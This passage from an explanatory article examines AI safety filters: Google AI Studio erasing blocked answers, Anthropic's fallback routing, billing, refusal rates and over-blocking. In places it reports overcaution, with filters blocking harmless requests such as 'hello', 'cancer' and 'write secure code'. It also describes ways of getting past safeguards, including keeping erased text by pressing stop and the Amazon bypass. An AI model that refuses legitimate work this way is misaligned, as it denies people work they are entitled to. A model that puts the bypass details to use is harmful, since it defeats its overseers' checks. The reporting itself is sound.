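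The posts are stronger evidence that the display changed than that the filter became stricter. Many people described the same difference between the old behaviour and the new one, and some had examples of both. Strictness is harder to judge from complaints, because users notice a block much more when it erases the answer. A user whose 600-word answer stopped at word 580 used to lose only the last twenty words and might not have mentioned it, but now loses the 580 already on the screen as well. The filter may also have become stricter, but showing that would require the share of answers blocked before and after March, which Google has not published.

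Kilpatrick gave Google's first answer in the main thread, saying he had not seen the change and asking for a screen recording. He added that AI Studio was generally "not a creative writing platform" but a place for developers to test models, and that the filter seemed to be "working as intended". Users responded with recordings, screenshots and a table comparing the old and new behaviour. Some objected that the site's purpose was irrelevant to whether finished text should disappear.

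In another thread from March, *Content blocked bug*, a Google representative described the change as a "safety check related update" that blocks content when it triggers a safety check. This description suggests that the change was deliberate, although the representative did not explain why Google now removed the harmless part of an answer too. The representative later promised to pass the complaints on to the team and keep users informed.

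Some users suspected Google of rewriting its terms to support Kilpatrick's position. In late March, one noticed a clause saying AI Studio was for professional or business use, not consumer use. Another user then found the same clause in the December 2025 version, from three months before answers began to disappear.

By May, Kilpatrick had posted in the thread again, but only to say that a problem with how error messages were displayed should now be fixed. Users replied that they had been asking about the filter for months. One had returned to AI Studio to check for changes and found none. Complaints about erased answers continued in June.

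In July, a user reported that the site paused for half a second to a second at the end of a blocked answer before removing the text. If the user pressed the stop button during that pause, the text stayed. Someone else had noted that a separate chat program connected to Google's models still showed the blocked text. Both observations suggest that the text reaches the user's computer and that AI Studio's web page then removes it. If so, the erasure does little to stop anyone who wants to keep the text.

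Google hasn't publicly explained why it would erase answers anyway, but there are plausible reasons. A truncated answer shows almost exactly where the filter acted, which helps people trying to get around it. The user with the battle scene asked for the rest with one short instruction, and an attacker could try the same with a dangerous procedure. The text before the cut may also already be harmful, as it occasionally was in Anthropic's test of its 2025 system.

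Users proposed ways to lose less text. *Strongly recommend optimizing 'Content blocked'!* suggested blurring only the flagged sentence, and another user asked for a way to save partial answers. Blurring would work only if the filter could find the right sentence. In roughly one in seven harmful answers, Alibaba's streaming filter would have blurred the wrong sentence or none. The filter would also have to keep checking the text that follows, since a dangerous procedure rarely fits in one sentence.

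The dispute appears unresolved. Users were still reporting erased answers in July. One participant said the filter seemed less harsh than two months earlier, but described using the Gemini website and app, not AI Studio. The main thread continued to draw views but few new replies. It had 313 replies and 13,611 views by 9 August, according to a forum listing under Balinor's post in *General meeting! Please provide your examples*. By 20 November, it had 322 replies and 22,303 views, according to the listing under Balinor's later post in *Please pay attention and provide your feedback*.

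These numbers don't show how many people the change affected. People posted because they were unhappy, and someone who never had an answer erased would have had little reason to join in. Many of the replies are one-line "daily reminders" to Kilpatrick, often from the same few users. The thread documents what the change was like for people who wrote long texts in AI Studio, and a disproportionate number of its posts are about role-play and Russian-language text.

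### Images and speech

Half an image is rarely of any use, so truncation makes little sense for pictures. A product can check the finished picture before showing it, and the user may not notice the check because they have to wait for the picture anyway. Problems arise when text appears first. In the forum thread *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a user described how Google's image model would produce text accepting a request for a picture, then a stock rejection would cut it off. One of the requests was for a cartoon character firing a gun, and the user could not tell which part of it was the problem. A reply in the thread suggested that copyright might be the cause and that the error message was just vague.

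Speech is the opposite case, because the product can't take back words the listener has already heard and can only truncate the response. But speech also leaves more time for checking. People speak at about 150 words a minute. At that rate, the 75-word chunk from the earlier example takes thirty seconds to say, while a model that writes 2,250 words a minute produces it in two. After the first chunk, a filter can check each new one long before the listener hears it.

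Some models produce audio directly, so a filter may have to check the sound as well as the words. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a classifier that runs while the model is speaking and blocks the output if it no longer matches the preset voice the user selected. The company added it because the model could unintentionally imitate another person's voice, including the user's. A transcript would not reveal this, since the words could be harmless.

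## What does a developer's program receive, and what happens when another model takes over?

A product can truncate or retract an answer only if its software detects that a filter has acted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signal this in different ways, and some of the signals are easy to miss.

### A block that looks like a success

Every response on the web begins with a status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, and those in the 400s and 500s mean an error. When a filter stops Claude, Anthropic's API returns code 200, the same as for an ordinary answer, so the program has to check the stop reason inside the response, which is "refusal". In a stream, the status code can't show that a block happened later, because the program receives it before the first word of the answer.

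The response usually also includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence that the developer can show to the user, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Sometimes both are missing. Even when present, they only identify a topic, so the developer can't tell the user which words set off the filter.

Many companies monitor their products by counting error codes. Such a monitor would still show a healthy service if filters blocked one answer in ten. Anthropic advises developers to log every block and every answer from a replacement model, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts. Some programmers prefer a block to raise an ordinary error. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) added one, called ClaudeRefusal, in *llm-anthropic 0.28*, a release of his tool for using Anthropic's models.

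OpenAI does send an error, and the mid-stream one described earlier has the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI uses the same code when it has temporarily withdrawn access to a model because of repeated suspicious activity. A developer needs to tell the two apart, since a user can reword a single request, but rewording won't restore withdrawn access.

If a developer sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can cut off one person's access, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation, so one customer's suspicious requests could stop the product for everyone else.

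Google has two interfaces for its Gemini models, and they handle blocks differently. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes one in which every answer ends with a finish reason. "STOP" means the model reached a natural end, "SAFETY" means a filter flagged harmful content, and "RECITATION" means the answer may have reproduced existing text. Other codes cover sensitive personal data and prohibited content, usually child sexual abuse material. The response can also include the filter's scores. Google's sample blocked answer scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content but 0.43 for its severity. These scores would help a developer judge whether a threshold is too strict. Anthropic's refusal response has no equivalent.

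When a filter blocks an answer, Google leaves the text field empty, even in streams, according to its programmer reference page *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*. However, an empty final piece can't remove the text already sent. In the forum thread *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a developer described a document that stopped partway through and asked what to show the user. The reply left the decision to the developer and mentioned that Google's own Gemini app would erase the whole response.

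According to Google's *Safety settings*, a block in Google's other interface produces an error with status code 400, or an error event if the answer is streaming. An error is easier to monitor, but its message can be misleading. The code "safety" covers both blocked questions and blocked answers, yet the sample message reads "modify your input and retry". Someone whose harmless question led to a flagged answer would not know what to change.

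| Service | What arrives when a filter stops a stream | Information about the cause | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A final event with the stop reason "refusal" | Usually a category and a sentence | No |
| OpenAI, for organisations with no data retention | An error event | The code "cyber_policy" | Yes |
| Google, finish-reason interface | An empty piece with a code such as "SAFETY" | The code, often with scores | No |
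| Google, newer interface | An error event | A code such as "safety" | Yes |

### Handing the answer to another model

A developer who uses Claude can have the API pass a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, instead of only showing a notice. The developer has to ask for this on every request. They can name up to three models, which the API tries in order, or use an option added in July 2026 that lets Anthropic choose a model according to the category of the block.

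According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send requests blocked on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, to different models depending on the subject. Cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. The models differ because Anthropic matches its filters to what each model can do. A request that is too risky for a very capable model may be acceptable for a weaker one, whose answer would help an attacker less. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is capable enough at hacking to need stricter cybersecurity filters than Opus 4.8, but not capable enough in biology to need stricter filters there.

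Anthropic doesn't recommend a fallback model for attempts to extract a model's reasoning, so in the default mode those requests stay blocked. A model that declines in its own words doesn't trigger a fallback either. If the replacement model is overloaded, the program receives the original block and the name of a model to try later. A developer who hasn't reserved enough capacity on the replacement model will therefore see more blocks at busy times.

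The user's experience depends on when the filter acts. Suppose a student asks Fable how a famous computer worm spread between offices. If the filter blocks the question before Fable has written anything, the API runs the same request on Opus 4.8. The stream opens under Opus 4.8's name and includes a marker that records the switch. The student gets a complete answer but waits slightly longer because of the failed attempt.

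Suppose Fable has streamed 300 tokens, or about 225 words, before the filter reacts. Those words stay in the answer. The API adds the marker and gives Opus the question and the visible text. Opus then continues from where Fable stopped, so the student receives one answer written by two models. Opus doesn't receive Fable's private reasoning, including any plan for how the explanation would end.

Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial text unless they have set up a fallback model, in which case that text becomes the first part of the finished answer. A setting in the developer's code therefore determines whether the student keeps those 225 words, even though the words are equally safe or unsafe either way. If they are already harmful, a fallback doesn't remove them.

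If the product doesn't stream, the student hasn't seen any text when the filter triggers. The API then drops Fable's 300 tokens, and Opus answers the question without receiving them. The answer is probably more coherent because one model wrote all of it, but the developer still pays for the dropped tokens.

A program can easily record the wrong model for these answers. In a midstream switch, the start of the stream has already named Fable, and only the marker and the usage record at the end identify Opus. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that, soon after Fable 5's release, several independent testers couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some test questions and Opus 4.8 answered others. A tester who credited every answer to Fable would have measured a mixture of the two models.

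### Staying with the second model

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends the developer's later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, provided those requests also allow a fallback. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The flagged material is still in the conversation, so trying Fable again would often mean paying for another blocked request. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, a fingerprint computed from the earlier messages, together with the model's name. It doesn't store the messages themselves for this purpose.

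Sticky routing also affects questions unrelated to the block. If the student turns from computer worms to a statistics problem in the same conversation, Opus will probably answer that too. These later answers carry no switch marker, because no model declined the questions. A developer who counts only markers will underestimate how many answers came from the weaker model, but the usage record gives the correct count. In June 2026, Anthropic applied sticky routing only to requests without streaming, but it now covers streaming requests too.

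Anthropic's own apps switch from Fable to Opus by default. According to Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, the user sees a notice about the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user selects Fable again. Anthropic and other companies have not always been this open about routing, as a later section describes.

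Going back to Fable can trigger another block, even if the new question is harmless, because the filters check the original request again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying. This will work better when the user typed the offending words than when the words came from a web page, a connected service or the app's stored memory, since the user may not know which source to change.

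Users can turn the switching off with a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged". If a message is then blocked, the conversation pauses, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable again or send it to a weaker model. Someone who chose Fable for a difficult problem might prefer this, because changing a few words could be enough to get an answer from Fable. But a long task stops until the user returns.

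### What a blocked answer costs

Anthropic charges API customers by the token, and charges more for output than for input. If a filter stops an answer midstream, the customer pays for the whole input and the output already streamed.

Anthropic has twice changed how it bills for requests that a filter blocks before the model writes anything, both times in 2026. On 2 June, it stopped charging for them, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). On 24 September, it began charging again for three categories: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract reasoning. Early blocks for cybersecurity and for other breaches of the usage policy are still free.

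Anthropic says it wants to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". People looking for a jailbreak may send thousands of variations of a prompt, and during the summer each early block cost them nothing. The company says it chose these three categories because they produce few false positives.

The fee may not deter such people much. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a 500-token prompt costs 0.4 cents, so 10,000 blocked attempts would cost $40. But a scientist who attaches 100,000 tokens of research papers pays 80 cents for a single block. Free blocks now count towards the limit on how many requests a customer can send, which they didn't in June, and this change may do more than the fee to slow down an attacker.

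The claim about false positives also needs care, at least in biology. Anthropic tells users that Fable 5 and 5.1 block a large fraction of the biology questions it considers dual-use, meaning that the answers could serve both legitimate research and an attack. It advises professional biologists not to rely on these models for research. Anthropic may therefore intend to block a virologist's legitimate question and may not count the block as a mistake, even though it affects the virologist in the same way.

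A typical request shows the effect on a bill. Suppose the input is 20,000 tokens and the full answer would be 600, close to the averages in the sample of Claude's traffic described earlier. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each cost $5 and $25. If nothing interrupts Fable, the input costs 16 cents and the answer 2.4 cents, for a total of 18.4 cents.

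If a filter stops Fable after 300 tokens of a streamed answer, the customer owes 16 cents for the input and 1.2 cents for the partial text. Opus then reads the same input plus those 300 tokens for 10.15 cents and writes the remaining 300 for 0.75 cents. The total is 28.1 cents, about 53% more than an uninterrupted answer from Fable.

| What happens | Charge for Fable 5.2 | Charge for Opus | Total |
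|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 18.4¢ | none | 18.4¢ |
| Cybersecurity block before any output | none | 11.5¢ | 11.5¢ |
| Biology block before any output | 16.0¢ | 11.5¢ | 27.5¢ |
| Midstream block, with streaming | 17.2¢ | 10.9¢ | 28.1¢ |
| Midstream block, without streaming | 17.2¢ | 11.5¢ | 28.7¢ |

These sums assume that both models count tokens the same way, and they exclude the models' reasoning, which would add to the output charges. Most of the extra cost comes from processing the input twice, so it grows with the length of the conversation. If a cybersecurity block comes before any output, the customer pays less than for a normal answer, but the answer comes from a weaker model. A customer with no fallback who gets a biology block pays 16 cents and receives no answer.

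Without a further discount, moving a long conversation to another model would cost far more. Customers can have Anthropic keep a processed copy of the earlier conversation, called a cache, so that the model doesn't process it again for every message. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cache reads at 10% of the normal input price for most models, and cache writes at 125% or more. Each model has its own cache, so switching models means writing the whole conversation to a new one. For a 200,000-token conversation on Opus 4.8, that costs $1.25, compared with 10 cents for reading an existing copy.

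Anthropic refunds the difference through a "fallback credit". The API applies the credit automatically when it handles the switch itself. Developers who write their own retry must claim it with a token from the blocked response, and the token expires after five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. They must also resend the same conversation and settings, because the API rejects a claim if anything that shapes the prompt has changed. Anthropic gives no credit for blocks on Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper and faster model.

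### What happens to a long task

An agent may work for hours, reading files and using tools such as web search. A single flagged file can block the current step and every later one for as long as the file stays in the conversation.

To continue with the same model, the developer has to reset the context. Anthropic says this can mean removing or rewording the part that triggered the block, or clearing the whole conversation. Its sample code clears everything, which is harmless in the example because the user has only written "Hello". An agent hours into a task would lose its record of the work unless the developer had saved a copy elsewhere.

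Removing only the flagged part is difficult. Fable 5.2's responses include blocks of reasoning, which the program sends back with each new request so that the model can build on them. If the developer changes an earlier message but still sends reasoning from a later turn, the API rejects the request with an error. So a developer who removes a file from twenty steps ago also has to remove the reasoning from the steps since.

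Switching to another model avoids the reset but loses some material. To use a tool, a model writes a structured instruction, which a filter can cut off partway, leaving it unreadable to any program. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), all at Anthropic, warn about this in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide from the week of Fable 5's release. After a midstream switch, the developer keeps the visible text but drops the first model's reasoning and any instructions for tools that run on the developer's own computers. For tools that Anthropic runs, such as its web search, the developer keeps an instruction if its result has arrived.

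When a task switches from Fable 5.2 to Opus, the API removes Fable's reasoning, even from completed steps. Opus can see what the agent wrote and what its tools returned, but it has to infer why Fable took those steps. If Fable ruled out an approach without saying so, Opus might try it.

If a filter acts after Anthropic's tools have already run, retrying the request also runs them again and adds their cost to the bill. Repeating fifty web searches, for instance, costs another 50 cents, plus the tokens for reading the results. Developers can avoid this by letting the second model continue the partial response, unless they have required a fixed output format or forced the model to use a tool. In those cases, Anthropic recommends showing the cost or the error to whoever sent the request instead of silently retrying.

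Large tasks often involve many agents, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand. Only the agent that triggers a block moves to the weaker model, while the others continue on Fable. A final report may combine work of different quality, with no obvious sign of which model produced each part. Each agent's requests also need their own fallback setting. Bricken and colleagues point out that retry buttons and similar features often build requests separately and leave the setting out, so a user who presses "retry" after a block may lose the fallback.

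In Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer, a blocked turn ends and the session goes idle, just as it does when the agent finishes normally. The program has to check two fields to tell the difference, because on a blocked turn one can read "end_turn", as if the agent had finished, and the other can be empty. A user who returns after an hour could easily mistake a blocked task for a completed one.

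Blocks are even easier to overlook in batch jobs, where a customer submits many requests at once and collects the results later. The API marks a blocked item as "succeeded", with "refusal" as its stop reason. If a researcher submits 10,000 medical abstracts for summarising and a filter blocks 300 of them, the job still reports 10,000 successes. If most of the missing summaries are about viruses and toxins, any statistics based on the rest will underrepresent those subjects.

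Automatic fallback doesn't work in batches, and adding the setting makes each item fail with an error. The researcher has to search the results for blocked items and send them to another model, either individually or as a new batch. Items blocked in a batch don't qualify for the fallback credit, so the researcher pays full price to write the second model's cache.

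## How often are harmless answers stopped, and whose?

The most detailed public figures on how often filters act come from Anthropic, and they range from 0.036% to 44%. The filters differed in strictness and in the topics they covered, and Anthropic calculated some rates per query, others per conversation or per session. None of the figures separates answers cut off midstream from requests blocked before the model wrote anything.

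### What the published rates count

Anthropic made a prototype of the 2025 filters as hard to break as it could. In two months of testing, none of the 183 active participants found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, and few people would use a chatbot that refuses nearly half of their requests.

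Anthropic then greatly expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. A version covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons blocked about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. A version covering only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the model's own refusal rate.

The increase of 0.38 percentage points comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. But a filter can only add refusals, so if Anthropic compared the same answers with and without the filters, all 19 were extra blocks, and the uncertainty is about how many a larger sample would contain. Sampling error alone would put the true figure between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

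Anthropic reports that the January 2026 successor refused 0.05% of queries. It measured this in December 2025 in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a trial in which a filter scores live traffic without affecting the answers. Anthropic compares this rate with the earlier 0.38%, a nearly eightfold drop, but the same study contains a fairer comparison. Anthropic's updated version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused 0.073% of queries, so the final system's rate was about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system was cheaper to run and performed better against jailbreakers.

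Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with much broader filters, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

| Filter | Published rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the 2025 filters | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
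| Improved version, four kinds of weapons | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic blocked |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | Extra refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| January 2026 version | 0.05% | Queries the filter would have refused on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |

### Exchanges, sessions and people

A filter that blocks 0.05% of queries could be as strict as one that affects 5% of sessions, because a session can include many queries. Suppose a filter has a 0.05% chance of blocking each exchange (one request and its answer), and the exchanges are independent. A session of 100 exchanges then has a 1 − 0.9995^100 = 4.9% chance of at least one block. Sessions that long are plausible in coding, where an agent may call the model at every step. If a session has only ten exchanges, a 5% session rate corresponds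 to about 0.5% per exchange, ten times the rate in the first example. Anthropic didn't define a session or give the average session length in the launch announcement, so nobody outside the company can convert one rate into the other.

A session rate also doesn't show how much of each session a block affects. A session counts once whether the weaker model gives a single answer or the app stays on that model for the next three hours.

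Users are likely to care more about how often they'll be blocked themselves. If exchanges are independent, someone who has 600 a month, or about 20 a day, has a 1 − 0.9995^600 = 26% chance of at least one block in that month and a 97% chance over a year. So a rate that looks negligible per exchange could mean that nearly every regular user is eventually blocked.

Blocks are probably not independent, however, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. If the filter blocks 5% of exchanges for 1% of users and none for everyone else, the overall rate is still 0.05%, but each affected user sees about 30 blocks a month.

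Anthropic expected this kind of concentration from the safeguards that Fable 5 originally applied to work on competing AI models. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would affect about 30% or more of their requests. The share would be lower if the organisations sent much more traffic than average, as AI developers may well do.

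### How many blocks are mistakes?

A refusal rate counts every block, right or wrong. A false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter blocks. Neither measures how likely it is that a given block was wrong.

A filter that blocks 0.05% of 100,000 exchanges stops 50 of them. If only one of the 100,000 is harmful, at most one block in 50, or 2%, is correct. Even if the filter catches the harmful exchange, the other 49 blocks are mistakes, which is a false-positive rate of 49 out of 99,999, or 0.049%. A company could fairly describe that rate as tiny, even though 98% of the blocked exchanges were harmless.

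Now suppose that 40 of the 100,000 exchanges are harmful and the filter catches them all. The refusal rate is still 0.05%, but 80% of the blocks are correct. Anthropic's published refusal rates don't include how common harmful exchanges are, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Attackers who send thousands of variations of a prompt would also raise the share of correct blocks without reducing how often the filter blocks everyone else.

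*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-positive rate for a different safeguard at Anthropic. After each answer, software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 1% measures disagreement with that classifier, so it excludes any mistakes the two share.

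A 1% false-positive rate is more tolerable here because the assessment comes after the answer and helps decide what people should review. If a live filter had the same rate, it would stop about 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations.

News reports sometimes mix up the two kinds of rate. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described a 60% reduction in false positives. These are different claims. If a filter goes from 100 interventions to 40, and 10 are correct in both cases, interventions fall by 60% but false positives fall by 67%, from 90 to 30. If the filter also made fewer correct interventions, part of the 60% drop would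 reflect weaker protection.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a spectrum of cybersecurity requests, from clearly harmless ones to clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of software exploits. In between are ambiguous requests, such as finding security vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers do. The filter blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests. It also blocks the probably harmless requests closest to the ambiguous ones, a range Anthropic calls the safety margin.

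The margin is there to catch harmful requests that the classifier scores too low. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request just past the filter may unlock only something in the margin, well short of the dangerous material.

Anthropic instructed the input classifier in its 2025 filters to flag every conversation in which a user tried to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. The rule targeted attackers, but it would also flag a child sharing a secret alphabet or a novelist sharing an invented language.

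The right margin depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful request does C times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1/(C + 1). With C at 1,000, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and about 999 of every 1,000 requests right at that threshold are harmless. A company that answers blocked requests with a weaker model has a reason to block more, because each wrongful block does less damage. If getting the weaker model's answer is only a tenth as bad as getting none, C rises to 10,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.01%.

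Anthropic used an argument of this kind for Fable 5, whose margin was much larger than at any earlier launch. In biology it went further and blocked almost everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic judged the model able to give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that legitimate work often looks the same as weapons work from outside. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that could tell these cases apart needed more research, which would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, so Anthropic released the model with a crude filter and planned to narrow it later.

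This is a good argument if the alternative really was a delay. A programmer got Fable 5 earlier and lost little, while a biologist could still use Opus 4.8 for biology and Fable 5 for other work. The argument gets weaker the longer the broad filter stays, because the biologist remains restricted so that other people can have access. It also depends on Anthropic's own estimate of the danger, and the company had a commercial interest in launching early.

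Safety margins also make claims about false positives hard to interpret, because Anthropic has used the term in two ways. *Redeploying Fable 5* calls blocks within the margin false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which covers the model's tests and risks, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". That definition excludes harmless requests that Anthropic meant to block, so the company could widen the margin, block more harmless requests and still report fewer false positives.

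### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline. Complaints began almost at once. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

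Anthropic had hidden its safeguards against work on competing AI models, but within days it agreed, after protests, to make them visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be broader than a hidden one, at least until the classifier improves.

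On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to vetted customers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's filters. The researchers had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

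Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could write the same exploit demonstration. According to Anthropic, the researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work that the filter blocked as a precaution. A safety margin is meant to allow for minor bypasses like this, but Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier to protect that margin.

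Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

Many users thought the model had become worse. The software blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking group found the cause in a day. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, had not changed, but the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reported that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower than in June on another benchmark, Apex Sway. The score fell most on tasks that involved monitoring software systems and was steadier on integration tasks. The scores alone don't establish that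 filtering caused the whole drop, but the unevenness is consistent with a filter that reacts to certain subjects.

The largest reported improvement came on 7 August, in biology. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms or explain biology for a course. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5.

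Fallbacks fell by 85%, and those that remained were more concentrated among specialists. A patient asking about a blood test may have gone from frequent fallbacks to almost none, while a virologist may have noticed no difference because Anthropic still meant to block virology.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios again reported an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, alongside the 60% for cybersecurity. The 85% is probably the August improvement announced again, since Anthropic describes the new model's biological safeguards as the same as those it deployed with Fable 5. Counting the reduction twice would wrongly suggest that only about 2% of the original fallbacks remained.

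Anthropic now allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, the kind of work at issue in June. But it also widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity filters because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. The company says these filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The comparison with Fable 5 uses its June filter, not the stricter July one that most users had experienced.

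Anthropic's own benchmark results show roughly how much the remaining blocks lower scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser filters, so a gap between their scores mostly reflects the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Kelly, writing for the AI company Waxell. Fable's score was therefore about 8% lower. paddo points out that the tasks that caused the gap did not involve cybersecurity.

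Fable 5.2, the November release, still hands flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models in most Claude applications.

### Biologists, security workers and fiction writers

The day after Fable 5's launch, the technology site The Register reported that a scientist's session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had switched models after he typed "hello!" (Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello ' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). The scientist, Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, said the switch happened on the first turn of essentially every session. The model had read no files and used no tools in the "hello!" session, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

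It seems unlikely that the greeting alone set off the filter. Coding tools also send the model text that the user never typed, such as standing instructions, and Fable's input checks cover that text too. A mention of disease research there could explain the repeated blocks, but the report doesn't establish the cause. The filter acted in nearly all of Famulare's sessions, compared with under 5% on average.

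Other biologists had similar trouble. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, and Silicon Canals reported that the model could not explain what a prion is without switching to Opus. These questions were harmless, but the filter was probably working as designed, since Anthropic had decided to launch with almost all of biology blocked.

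Even the narrow filters of 2025 affected some subjects much more than others. Anthropic tested its chemical weapons filter on 1,000 harmless chemistry queries from WildChat. The model refused 3.6% by itself, and the filters blocked another 3.4%. That 3.4% is about nine times the 0.38 percentage points in general traffic, although the two samples came from different products.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects the results of independent testers who tried to benchmark Fable 5 in June. How often answers were stopped varied greatly by subject.

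| Test | Share of tasks affected | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a mix of ten tests | About 8%, mostly science | Still ranked first, with Opus 4.8's answers included |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 9% refused | 53%, still the highest score at the time |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | About 35% | 22.8% passed without a switch, 17.6% with one |
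| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% | Depends on who gets credit for Opus's answers |

The clearest example is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks for AI models, scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the blocked questions, and at 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. The difference comes from questions that Fable's filter blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so the filter must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. On Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, counting blocks as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A company choosing a model by that index would hardly notice the filter, even though it would make Fable unusable for a chemistry department without a fallback.

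On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 may have passed fewer of the switched tasks because Opus took over, or because those tasks were harder to begin with. These benchmarks don't estimate how often an ordinary user meets a block, because they contain far more difficult science than everyday conversations do. But their questions are harmless exam material, so nearly all of the blocks were false positives.

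Security workers reported the same pattern. Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, found that asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" was enough to trigger a switch to Opus, according to The Context (2026). Another researcher said that a request for a code review did the same, and a user trying to edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect" filed a bug report. Suiche suspected that a list of keywords triggered the switches. Anthropic's classifiers are trained models, not word lists, but a trained classifier can still rely too heavily on vocabulary. Security workers regularly use the same terms as attackers, often when asking for help with defense.

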